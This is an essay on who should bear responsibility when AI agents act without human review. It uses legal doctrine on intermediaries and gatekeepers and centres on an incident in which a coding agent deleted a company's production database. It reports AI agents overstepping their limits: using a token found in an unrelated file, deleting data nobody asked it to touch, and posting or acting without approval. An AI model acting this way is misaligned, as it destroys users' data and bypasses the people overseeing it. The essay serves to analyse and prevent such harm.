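# Who should be responsible when AI agents act without a human in between

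## An AI agent deletes a database: who could have stopped it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. When a chatbot only gives advice, a person has to act on it, and may choose not to if the advice seems odd. No rule is needed for this check to exist, but it disappears when an agent acts on its own. Someone then has to decide who should provide a check instead, and who should pay for any damage if nobody does.

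Both jobs could stay with the person or firm that set the agent to work, or go to a company further along the chain: the one that trained the model, the one that runs the agent product, or the one whose service the agent acts on. Each of these companies might serve as a gatekeeper, a third party that can prevent a wrong by withholding its cooperation. An incident in April 2026 involved all four parties, and two of them published detailed accounts of it.

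### The deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud host that rents out computers and storage over the internet, and wrote code in Cursor, an editor with a built-in AI agent. On Friday 24 April 2026, that agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic. The fullest account of that day is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

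The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the software where programmers try out changes before they reach the production environment, the live version that customers use. Partway through, it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail didn't work. It then set about deleting a Railway volume, which is a virtual disk, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

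A language model only produces text, so it relies on the agent program around it to delete anything. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, to read a file or run a command, for example. The program executes the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next request. In this case, the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to the staging task. An access token is a long string of characters that a program sends with a request to gain access to a service. Anyone who holds the token can use it. PocketOS had created this one to add and remove web addresses for its services.

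The agent then ran one command, which sent one request to Railway's API. An API, or application programming interface, lets a program send requests to a service, where a person would click buttons on a web page. The request contained the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID. Railway's server checked the token, accepted it and deleted the volume. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds. The deletion removed the production database and the volume's backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups."

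On Saturday morning, people came to collect their rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. PocketOS had restored the newest backup it could find, which was three months old, so every reservation and sign-up from those three months was missing. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. His newest customers were not in the restored database, though the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

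More than thirty hours after the deletion, Crane wrote, Railway could not tell him whether it could get the data back. He announced the recovery on Sunday, according to Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, an ABC News report. In it, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after he and Crane connected. Railway's engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets any up. The deletion had cascaded through Railway's records in a way that made the backups look unavailable, so Crane could find nothing newer than a three-month-old copy and fell back on that before Railway recovered the data.

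The two accounts do conflict over the token. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", with power over everything. He was wrong about environments, because in January 2026 Railway's *Public API Reference* already described a project token limited to a single environment. Abdelwahab says PocketOS's token had account-wide access, the broadest kind, and that a suitable narrower one existed. He also concedes that the steps for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick", and that the easiest route produced a token with more power than the job needed.

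Crane was closer to the truth about operations. According to Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, an ordinary token covers a whole account, one workspace, or one environment, and none can be limited to editing web addresses. A token confined to staging would have prevented the deletion. But if the web addresses belonged to the live service, the job required a token that worked in production, and the documentation suggests that such a token could probably have deleted the production volume too. Railway did have finer permissions under OAuth, a login method by which a user grants an outside application specific powers, but a Railway employee told the forum user brezzy1337 around March 2026 that personal tokens skip that check entirely.

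### The 48-hour delay

Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services, already had a safeguard against this kind of accident. When someone deleted a volume there, Railway delayed the deletion for 48 hours and emailed a link to undo it. But Railway carried out deletions immediately when a program requested them through the API.

Railway's staff knew about the gap. On 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its data, the customer antjanlaban (2026) deleted the wrong volume with the same API request and asked in *Postgres volume lost* whether any copy survived. An employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only dashboard deletions and quoted the API documentation, which warned that the request would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". The customer described the mistake as their own and mentioned no agent. The employee did not mention disaster backups,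 and it is unclear from the thread whether they could have helped.

The API and the web page differ because one was meant for scripts and the other for people. By Abdelwahab's account, the API does what a program asks once the program has proved who it is, and automated scripts depend on that. A script repeats steps that a programmer wrote and hopefully tested, whereas a person using a web page may click the wrong button and so gets a second chance. An agent uses the API as a script does, but it makes up its steps as it goes along, and some of them are wrong. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) says, "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." Crane similarly told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop."

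Within days Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. sungkhum raised the PocketOS case on Railway's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and was told that the dashboard and the API had been using separate deletion routines and that both now had the 48-hour delay.

Crane had asked for something stricter, a confirmation that no agent could complete by itself, such as a text message to a human. That would stop every deletion until a person responded, including the routine ones that scripts perform at night. A delay refuses nothing, and it doesn't require anyone to judge in advance whether a request is sensible. Somebody only has to notice within two days that the data has gone. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes. (A delay helps much less with an action that has to take effect at once to be of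 any use, such as a payment at a shop counter.)

Railway's fix also protects only Railway's customers, and newer models have caused similar losses elsewhere. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. In October, Tom's Hardware published *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, about an agent with access to a production server that held a finished season.

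### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and the reply made the incident famous. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken, wrote "I violated every principle I was given", and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

This text is poor evidence of why the agent did anything. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that a model generates such statements from patterns in its training data and from the conversation in front of it. When that conversation already contains the disaster and the rules against it, a model asked for an explanation is likely to produce an orderly apology, whatever process produced the original command. The guess about staging may be right, but it remains a hypothesis until someone checks it against the log of what the agent read and wrote before the deletion.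 Railway's statement that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" calls for the same caution, because Railway's servers received a request and a token, with no record of any reasoning behind them.

The reply is more useful for the rule it quotes, which forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" (git is a program that tracks versions of code). Read literally, the rule doesn't cover deleting a disk at a cloud host. Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own were both text for the model to read, and neither could stop a command from running. Crane takes the episode as proof that these two safeguards failed at once, but later in his post he calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing" and asks for enforcement in the token system and the API.

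### What each company could see, and what it could block

PocketOS was the deployer, the person or firm that sets an agent to work for its own purposes. An individual who asks an agent to book a flight is also a deployer. PocketOS could see its own files, including the one containing the token, and it chose how much freedom the agent had. It could have created a narrower token, kept the token away from the agent, or stored a recent backup with another company. Crane says he had no idea what the token could do and would never have stored it if he had known, which is believable given what Railway concedes about how customers created tokens. The missing independent backup is harder to excuse, since the documentation he quotes against Railway contained the warning. Once the command was running, nobody at PocketOS could have stopped it, because nine seconds is too short for a person to notice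 and step in.

Cursor was the platform operator, the company that runs the agent product, connects the model to its tools and sets the permissions. (SpaceX has since acquired it, according to Stratechery's *Anysphere*, named after the company behind Cursor.) Cursor's software handled both the task and the proposed command before the command ran, so it could have compared them, and it had ways to stop the command. In May 2026, a few weeks after the incident, Cursor's *Agent Security* stated that commands need the user's approval by default. Cursor's *Terminal*, from the same month, says instead that commands run automatically by default in a sandbox, a sealed-off area from which they can reach only a list of approved internet addresses, which does not include Railway's. Under either default, a request to Railway should have waited for a human.

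Either the safeguard failed or someone had switched it off. Users could choose a mode called "Run Everything", which skips all the checks, though Cursor tells them on its security page never to use it. Crane's post doesn't say which mode PocketOS had chosen, and this is the most important missing fact in the case. PocketOS had given up its own veto if it had turned the approvals off. Otherwise, Cursor's product did not do what its documentation promised. Cursor has since changed the options. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the recommended setting since 29 May 2026 has been an automatic review, in which a second, smaller AI model checks the riskier commands and the user sees only some of them. Since 1 October users can also require approval before the agent reads files outside the project folder, but by default it can still read them freely.

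Anthropic, the developer that trained the underlying model, could not have known what was on PocketOS's disk, but it did know how the model tended to behave. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, came out in February, about two months before the deletion. During internal trials, staff had asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site for sharing code, without giving it a login. Instead of asking for one, the model searched an internal system, found another user's token, and used it. In a second case, it found a token for the messaging service Slack and posted in a public channel from its user's account. Anthropic described the model as "at times overly agentic" and prone to risky actions without permission.

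The same document reports that Anthropic ran the model through more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which could lead it to delete data volumes, and found it more consistently cautious about destructive actions than its predecessor. Anthropic concluded that none of the problems reached a worrying level. So it had seen one part of the PocketOS incident, the use of a borrowed key, in its own offices, and had measured an improvement on the other part, the deletion. It could have trained the model harder to ask before using a token it happened to find. That would have reduced the risk for every customer, but the model would still sometimes have failed to ask.

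Railway was the tool provider, the company whose service the agent acts on. It was the only one of the four that could certainly have stopped the deletion at the last moment, since its own server carried it out. But it knew much less about the reason for the request. Abdelwahab writes that the API treated it like any other request with a valid token, and nothing in his description suggests that Railway could tell an agent from a script. Cooper describes what happened as a "rogue customer AI", which is fair but incomplete, because the agent was the customer's but the API that deleted the data without a delay was Railway's.

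No one in this chain had all the information needed to spot the mistake. Cursor's software had the task, which concerned staging, but the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Railway's records could show which service and environment the volume belonged to, but nothing in the request indicated that the work was supposed to stay in staging. A programmer at the dashboard might well have spotted the mistake, because they would have known the task and seen the volume's name on the screen.

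The usual terms for describing such events don't fit Railway's position well. The *PocketOS* page of the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists PocketOS as the deployer, Cursor and Anthropic as developers, and PocketOS and the car rental businesses among those harmed. It lists Railway's API among the "implicated systems" but doesn't list the company itself in any role.

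### Preventing, paying and explaining

Responsibility for the deletion can mean a duty to prevent such harm, to pay for it, or to explain it, and different parties can owe each duty. Railway could prevent the next such deletion by changing its own software, and it made that change within days. This does not mean that Railway owes the rental businesses compensation for their losses that Saturday.

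The duty to explain has had the least attention and was the least well met. Crane and Railway each published a long account, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Without their accounts, outsiders still cannot tell whether an approval prompt appeared or what the model had read before it wrote the command.

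Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, comes in two main forms. Under strict liability, a party pays however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a rental business sued over its lost bookings. If the law made deployers strictly liable, PocketOS would pay regardless of how clearly Railway had labelled its tokens. Under negligence, that labelling would matter, as would the token left in a file, the lack of a separate backup and the approval setting in Cursor. If Railway were the defendant, the forum thread of 13 April would hurt its defence, since it shows that staff knew how the API could destroy a customer's data and that the delay did not apply. The contracts between the companies might block any of these claims. Crane wrote that he had contacted legal counsel.

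Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Publicity can do the same, but mostly for victims who can attract it, as the two deletions at Railway suggest. The customer who lost data on 13 April got a quotation from the documentation. Crane, whose post had more than 6.8 million views according to Leib, got his data back and a change to the API in under a week. Cooper says that improvements to the platform were already under way before the incident, so perhaps the API would have changed anyway.

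## What the human intermediary did before acting on advice

Nobody at PocketOS had to agree to the deletion. If the model had only given advice, a programmer would have had to run the command. That programmer would have been a human intermediary, the person who receives an AI system's advice and decides whether to carry it out. Intermediaries have an informal veto because they can notice that something is wrong and choose not to act, even though no rule requires them to check.

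Bad advice is not carried out if the intermediary does nothing because they are puzzled, busy or away from their desk, but an agent's action goes ahead unless someone stops it.

How well the veto works depends on the person and their position. They have to understand the context well enough to see when the advice doesn't fit. They need time to think, and they must be able to refuse, which is hard for a junior employee whose manager expects them to follow the software. They also need something to lose, such as a job, a professional licence or their own files, since otherwise they have little reason to check the advice carefully.

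A formal approval rule lists actions that must wait until a particular person says yes, so it doesn't cover actions that aren't on the list. An intermediary can balk at any action, including a mistake that no rule-writer foresaw. But an intermediary may never consider whether to go ahead, while an approver has to give an answer.

Supervision after the fact, such as reading an agent's log the next morning, cannot prevent an action. It can only limit the damage, unless something like Railway's 48-hour delay leaves time to undo it.

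### From the veto to a legal duty

The case for making somebody legally responsible for a replacement runs as follows:

1. People who received bad advice stopped some of it from causing harm.
2. An agent that acts directly removes that check.
3. Nobody will replace the check adequately without legal pressure.
4. So the law should assign it to someone.

The argument also has to assume, though the list omits it, that a replacement would prevent enough harm to be worthwhile. That depends partly on how much bad advice people reject, because if they caught almost none, there would be little to replace.

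### How often people reject bad advice

Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice automation bias. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured it with seven short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. They recruited 359 people through a university laboratory and gave 238 of them an AI chatbot they could consult or ignore. Without telling the participants, the researchers made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong one to others.

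Participants consulted the chatbot on about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers and rejected 20.2%. They rejected only 7.3% of its correct answers, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

The 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often reach those wrong answers by themselves. Participants with no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was right and 31.5% of those on which it was wrong. By that measure, bad advice lowered the share they solved by about 14 percentage points, including puzzles on which they never asked for advice.

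More time did little to help people reject wrong advice from the chatbot. In a second experiment with 485 people, some had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had no time limit. People followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. On a puzzle with no chatbot, the limit cut correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. People seem to have used extra time to solve puzzles themselves, but not to check answers they had asked the chatbot for.

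In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In some groups, they won 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither won nor lost money by declining. The table shows how often people declined.

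| Experiment | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a, no money at stake | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, no money at stake | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4, advice shown unasked, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4, advice shown unasked, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

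Everyone was free to refuse, but people with AI advice almost stopped doing so. When no money was at stake, correct answers also fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right.

Having 10 cents to lose made only a small difference. Shaw and Nave found a larger effect in a third experiment with 450 people, described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. A 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on each answer together raised the rejection of wrong advice from 20% to 42%. The feedback may have mattered more than the money, since it showed people that the chatbot made mistakes. It is hard to extrapolate from such small sums to someone who could lose a job or a company's database.

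*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a setting closer to real work, a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect where call workers use a computed risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical glitch made some of the scores wrong, and the workers followed the tool less often in those cases, apparently without discovering the glitch. They were free to contradict the score, and unlike somebody guessing the colour of a turtle, they had something to compare the advice with, because they could still look up the correct records.

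People do stop some bad advice, and probably more of it when they know something the machine doesn't. But they stop much less than one might hope. If the puzzle results generalize, a law that treated every human intermediary as a reliable check would be wrong most of the time.

### Blame without control

Some human intermediaries have little power to prevent a failure but can still take the blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares them to the part of a car that folds in a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew with only minutes to work out what was wrong. Much of the blame fell on the pilots.

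According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum in March 2026, and an engineer had an in-house AI agent analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, an employee acted on it, and for almost two hours staff had access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see. The Information, which broke the story, called the agent "rogue". The agent did post without permission, but its advice did no damage until a person followed it.

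Meta's spokesperson said that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks". By that account, the informal veto plainly failed. Whether the engineer was also a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little control over, depends on whether they had the time and means to test the advice, which the spokesperson didn't address. The spokesperson noted that the forum post carried a disclaimer and that the employee knew a bot had written it, but neither fact would have helped anyone find the error.

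### One bad instruction, relayed and executed

Suppose a fraudster poses as a furniture shop's timber supplier and emails the shop asking it to pay this month's £18,000 invoice into a new bank account.

If the shop has an AI assistant that only reads email and reports, the assistant misses the fraud and tells the bookkeeper that the supplier has changed banks and that the invoice is due on Friday. The bookkeeper may miss it too, and pay. But she spoke to the supplier yesterday and he didn't mention a new bank, so she might phone him first, even though the shop has no rule requiring it.

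If the shop has an agent with access to its bank account, the agent reads the same email, draws the same conclusion and pays. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, but here the bookkeeper has no chance to catch it before the money is sent.

One can estimate the value of that chance. Let *p* be the probability that a payment instruction is bad, *L* the loss if somebody carries it out, and *v* the share of bad instructions that the bookkeeper rejects. The expected loss per instruction is *pL* with the agent and *p*(1 − *v*)*L* with the assistant, so the veto is worth *pvL*. If one instruction in 10,000 is fraudulent, the loss is £18,000, and she rejects one bad instruction in five, as people did in the puzzle experiment, the veto is worth 0.0001 × 0.2 × £18,000, or 36 pence per payment, about the cost of a minute of her time. If one in a hundred is fraudulent, it is worth £36.

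Replacing the veto is therefore worthwhile for some actions but not others. With the assistant, the bookkeeper was already handling the payment, so checking it took almost no extra work. With the agent, a new check adds expense and mistakenly delays some good payments.

### Whether the veto has moved to the moment of delegation

The bookkeeper could also have protected the shop when she set up the agent, by forbidding it to pay new accounts. The best objection to the claim that agents remove the human check is that a person still decides, only earlier. Medsker and Virmani (2026) make a related point in their opinion piece *The accountability vacuum*. They argue that calling an agent "autonomous" when it deletes a production environment hides the choices of the people who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment.

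Delegation does give a person plenty of time, complete freedom to refuse, and just as much to lose. What they lack is the context of the particular action, because the action doesn't exist yet. The bookkeeper can forbid payments to new accounts if she thinks of this fraud in advance. If the real supplier sends the same invoice twice by mistake, her rule does nothing, although she would probably have remembered paying it the first time. So an agent removes the check on each particular action and leaves a coarser check on the kinds of action that somebody foresaw. (Permission prompts, or a model trained to refuse, may restore some of what is missing.)

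The harm may also fall on people who delegated nothing, such as those who came to collect rental cars that Saturday.

Medsker and Virmani object that a deployer can't keep the finer check by watching the agent work, because agents act faster than people can intercept them. The nine seconds at PocketOS support their objection. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 review of earlier research with no experiment of its own, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that watching agents makes people worse at watching them. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging a rapid stream of plans, tool calls and requests for permission. After enough requests, they approve without paying much attention. They also do less of the underlying work, so they gradually lose the skill they would need to recognise a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as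 an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to step in when a machine fails as the machine does more of the work.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour plans that are easy to skim, whether or not they are sound.

Much of the evidence for lost skill comes from older kinds of automation, early studies of AI use and programmers' self-reports. Nobody yet knows how large the effect is for people who supervise agents. The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. That difference is real, but people might still learn the harder task. The paper suggests ways to help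 them, such as planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices, or having people regularly do the work without AI.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop watching an agent, checking moves into the software around it, which sets permissions, keeps records and can pause or reverse an action. They read 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, and noted which of these functions each one clearly described. Forty clearly described the tools the agent used, and 37 the records it left. Only six clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action. Four clearly described a checker independent of the agent, two a way to repair the damage, and one a way to challenge what had happened.

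One person coded the documents, and the sample was not random. The counts reflect what the documents disclose, not how many products have checkpoints. Another 40 documents described checkpoints in part. Still, if the veto has moved into software, outsiders can rarely confirm it. They can usually confirm that the software keeps records, which help with supervision after the fact.

### How courts have relied on the intermediary

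The intermediary's choice can also affect who pays. An injured person usually has to prove that the defendant's conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning one close enough for the law to impose liability. If somebody else made a free choice between the conduct and the harm, a court may treat that choice as an intervening cause, which breaks the chain of causation. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999), the Supreme Court of New Jersey quotes an example in which a drug maker fails to mention a risk, but the doctor knows about it from another source, takes it into account and prescribes the drug anyway. The doctor's decision may then free the maker from liability. A company whose chatbot gave bad advice could similarly argue that the user chose to follow it.

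It wouldn't always win. The court also explained that conduct can be a proximate cause without being the only cause, provided it was a substantial factor in the harm, and that judges draw the line partly on policy grounds.

American courts have a firmer rule for prescription drugs. Manufacturers normally have to warn the people who use their products. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker, which never meets the patient, satisfies this duty by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. Judge John Minor Wisdom gave the classic reason in the 1970s when he wrote that the doctor's choice rests on "a knowledge of both patient and palliative".

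The duty to warn patients returns to the maker when no doctor exercises that judgment. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a federal appeals court required the maker of a polio vaccine to see that warnings reached the people receiving it, because mass vaccination clinics had no doctor to weigh each person's risks. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, states the general rule that a maker must warn patients directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that doctors will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

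*Perez* concerned a company's responsibility to patients when it advertises to them directly but a doctor provides the product. Wyeth sold Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin of a woman's upper arm. The women who sued said Wyeth advertised it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* without mentioning any dangers, including pain and scarring when a doctor removed it. The lower courts dismissed their claims, holding that Wyeth's duty was to warn doctors.

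The Supreme Court of New Jersey reversed that decision by five votes to two. It reasoned that the doctrine was based on the assumption that the doctor chose the drug and the maker could not reach the patient. A company that spends heavily on advertising to patients can hardly claim to be unable to warn them. The court therefore held that a maker that markets directly to patients must warn them too, though it presumed that a maker that followed federal advertising rules had done so. It also refused to hold that the doctor's role automatically breaks the chain of causation, and left juries to divide the blame between doctor and manufacturer. It sent the case back to the lower court without finding Wyeth liable.

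Other courts did not follow New Jersey. In *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2022), a man who blamed the drug Cialis for his stroke asked the Supreme Court of Washington for the same exception. The court refused, noting that every state had adopted the doctrine in some form, that only New Jersey had made an exception for advertising, and that courts in Texas and Arizona had rejected one. The defence-side legal blogger Bexis (2026) counts 37 states whose highest court or legislature has adopted the doctrine. Lawyers and students still argue for exceptions, as the law student Farpour (2025) did for weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic.

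The Washington court's reasoning matters more for AI than the count of states. The plaintiff's side cited medical research to show that advertising changes what doctors prescribe. The court answered that state law requires doctors to use independent judgment, so it could presume that they do. It would be much riskier to presume the same of people who follow AI advice, because most of them have no licence to lose and no legal duty to think for themselves, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that many of them don't use independent judgment.

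### What carries over to agents

The vaccination clinics are a closer parallel to AI agents than Norplant is. Norplant patients always saw a doctor, whose role, the New Jersey court conceded, could "never be insubstantial". At the clinics, nobody weighed the risks for each patient. A company that sells an agent to work without step-by-step approval likewise knows that nobody will weigh each action, so it can't sensibly rely on a human judgment that its product is designed to make unnecessary. Under the reasoning in *Perez*, a company that urges customers to stop watching its agent would also have little basis for blaming them when they do, but few courts seem willing to accept that reasoning even for drugs.

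The drug cases are less useful for deciding what a company must do instead, because they concern who should receive a warning. A patient can read a warning before taking a drug, but a deployer has no time to act on one when the agent is seconds away from deleting a database. To replace the intermediary's informal veto, a company would have to block or delay the action, and the learned intermediary doctrine doesn't require anyone to do that.

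Liability can still be disputed when an agent acts without a human intermediary. A court has little reason to treat the agent's action as a free human choice, so the model developer and the platform operator lose one possible defence. But they can still point to the human deployer's earlier choice to give the agent its task and access and leave it to work alone.

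## What a gatekeeper is, and four tests for choosing one

Other parts of the law do hold people liable for failing to block someone else's wrong. An accountant can be liable for a client's fraud, and an employer can be penalized for hiring someone who has no right to work in the country. The law professor Reinier Kraakman examined when such duties make sense, and most later writers start from his answer.

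Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, studied private parties who neither commit a wrong nor gain most from it, but who might be able to disrupt it by withholding their cooperation. He called holding them liable "gatekeeper liability". For example, a company that wants to sell shares to the public needs an auditor to certify its accounts, and it normally hires an underwriter, a bank that organises the sale. If the accounts are false and either the auditor or the underwriter refuses to cooperate, the company will struggle to cheat investors.

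A gatekeeper's main tool is the power to withhold goods or services. It doesn't need the power to arrest or fine people. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) compares withholding to an employer's threat to fire an employee who takes risks. An AI agent depends on other companies' services for almost everything it does, so several companies hold this power over it.

### Bouncers, chaperones and similar roles

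*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) explains Kraakman's distinction between gatekeepers who act as bouncers and those who act as chaperones. A bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, like a shop that won't sell alcohol to someone without identification. A chaperone has a long, close relationship with a client and uses it to watch and influence what the client does. An auditor who goes through the same company's books every year is a chaperone.

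Bouncers take little effort to run because they need only a fact or two about each person, but they turn away harmless people who fail the test. A chaperone can make finer judgments but has to learn the client's business first. An online shop that refuses orders from all AI agents is a bouncer, while Cursor's software, which can examine each command before running it, is closer to a chaperone. Railway's 48-hour delay fits neither description because it applies to every deletion, so Railway doesn't have to judge any of them.

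A whistleblower reports a wrong to the authorities and may have no power to stop it. One person can be both a whistleblower and a gatekeeper. American auditors, for example, must report illegal acts they discover and can refuse to certify false accounts.

Coffee's *Understanding Enron* discusses reputational intermediaries, professionals who pledge their own reputation to vouch for information. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy, 2001) gives the example of a company offering securities worth $50 to buyers who don't trust it. The buyers will pay $50 if a gatekeeper they trust confirms the value. A gatekeeper that vouches for a $50 value when the securities are worth only $25 may earn a fee now, but it risks losing the trust that made its word valuable.

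*Should We Trust the Gatekeepers?* (Ganuza and Gómez, 2005) points out that Kraakman's definition is broader than Coffee's, since it covers anyone whose product or service a wrongdoer needs. The broader definition suits AI agents better because a cloud host like Railway doesn't vouch for its customers, and people don't choose a car rental company based on which host stores its bookings.

Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, uses the term "enforcer-firms" for large companies that regulators require to police other businesses. Facebook has to monitor the privacy practices of app developers, and American Express has to watch for deception by independent debt collectors and call centres. Van Loo contrasts this with a 2012 order that made Facebook hire an outside auditor to certify Facebook's compliance. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, and Facebook could then hire a different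 one. An enforcer-firm is usually a customer of the business it polices, or a partner that business needs to keep, so its threat to leave is more powerful. A large bank or online shop may have similar power over the people who send agents to it. Van Loo warns that a badly designed system of this kind would give private companies the authority of a regulator without the accountability.

The term "AI-gatekeepers" already has another meaning. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, uses it for auditors, law firms and specialist companies that help corporations check whether they comply with AI rules. New York City, for example, requires independent bias audits of hiring algorithms. The auditor assesses a system and reports on it but can't block an agent's next command. Langenbucher rejects strict liability for these firms, partly because experts haven't agreed on what "fairness" and "explainability"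 mean, so it's hard to say what a proper check would be. That argument is weaker for a company whose job is to stop an agent from deleting a live database, since everyone agrees that the deletion would be a mistake.

### Kraakman's four conditions

Zittrain quotes the four conditions that Kraakman set for making somebody a gatekeeper by law. In plainer words, they are:

1. **Deterrence:** the penalties that the law can realistically impose on wrongdoers fail to deter serious misconduct.
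2. **Incentives:** private reasons to act as a gatekeeper are missing or too weak.
3. **Reliability:** the gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct, whatever the wrongdoers want and whoever else they could turn to.
4. **Cost:** legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people, because a gatekeeper that has to be suspicious of everyone becomes harder for everyone to deal with.

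Deterrence often fails in company fraud because managers can cause far larger losses than they could repay, so they have less reason to fear damages. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof. Managers of a company close to bankruptcy may also feel they have little left to lose. An auditing firm has other clients and a business to protect, so the threat of damages should worry it more.

Scholars disagree about whether auditors and underwriters need that threat. Some argue that a large audit firm has invested so much in its reputation that it will protect it without legal pressure. Partnoy finds this odd, because the same scholars usually accept that reputation is not enough to keep companies selling shares honest. A gatekeeper also weighs a fee it can earn now against a loss of trust that may never happen. The legal threat can be weak too, because the company selling the shares generally promises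 to cover the underwriters' losses, so underwriters rarely pay damages for fraud.

Reliability depends on what happens after a gatekeeper says no. If an underwriter turns down a dishonest company and a less careful bank takes the job, the refusal protects nobody. Kraakman wrote in 1998 that when misconduct is deliberate, success depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can get around honest gatekeepers. American law requires every listed company to have its accounts audited, but a company can still look for a more obliging auditor.

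Ganuza and Gómez turn the question of cost into a small mathematical model. Let *p* be the probability that a client is dishonest. A dishonest client causes an expected loss of *L*(*x*), which falls as the gatekeeper puts in more effort *x*, and an honest client causes none. The effort costs *C*(*x*). A gatekeeper that can't tell which sort of client it has should choose the *x* that minimises

*pL*(*x*) + *C*(*x*).

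A gatekeeper should keep checking until another hour would cost more than the loss it would prevent on average. Suppose another week of auditing costs £50,000 and would cut the expected loss from a dishonest client by £1 million. If one client in 50 is dishonest, the week saves £20,000 on average and isn't worth it. If the auditor notices something that raises the probability to one in five, the week saves £200,000 on average and is worth it.

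So an auditor should look harder once it has grounds for suspicion, but it can save money by pretending it noticed nothing. Ganuza and Gómez show that courts may not need to find out what the auditor noticed. A general standard of professional care may be enough to make auditors check properly, if courts can set one that takes this pretence into account.

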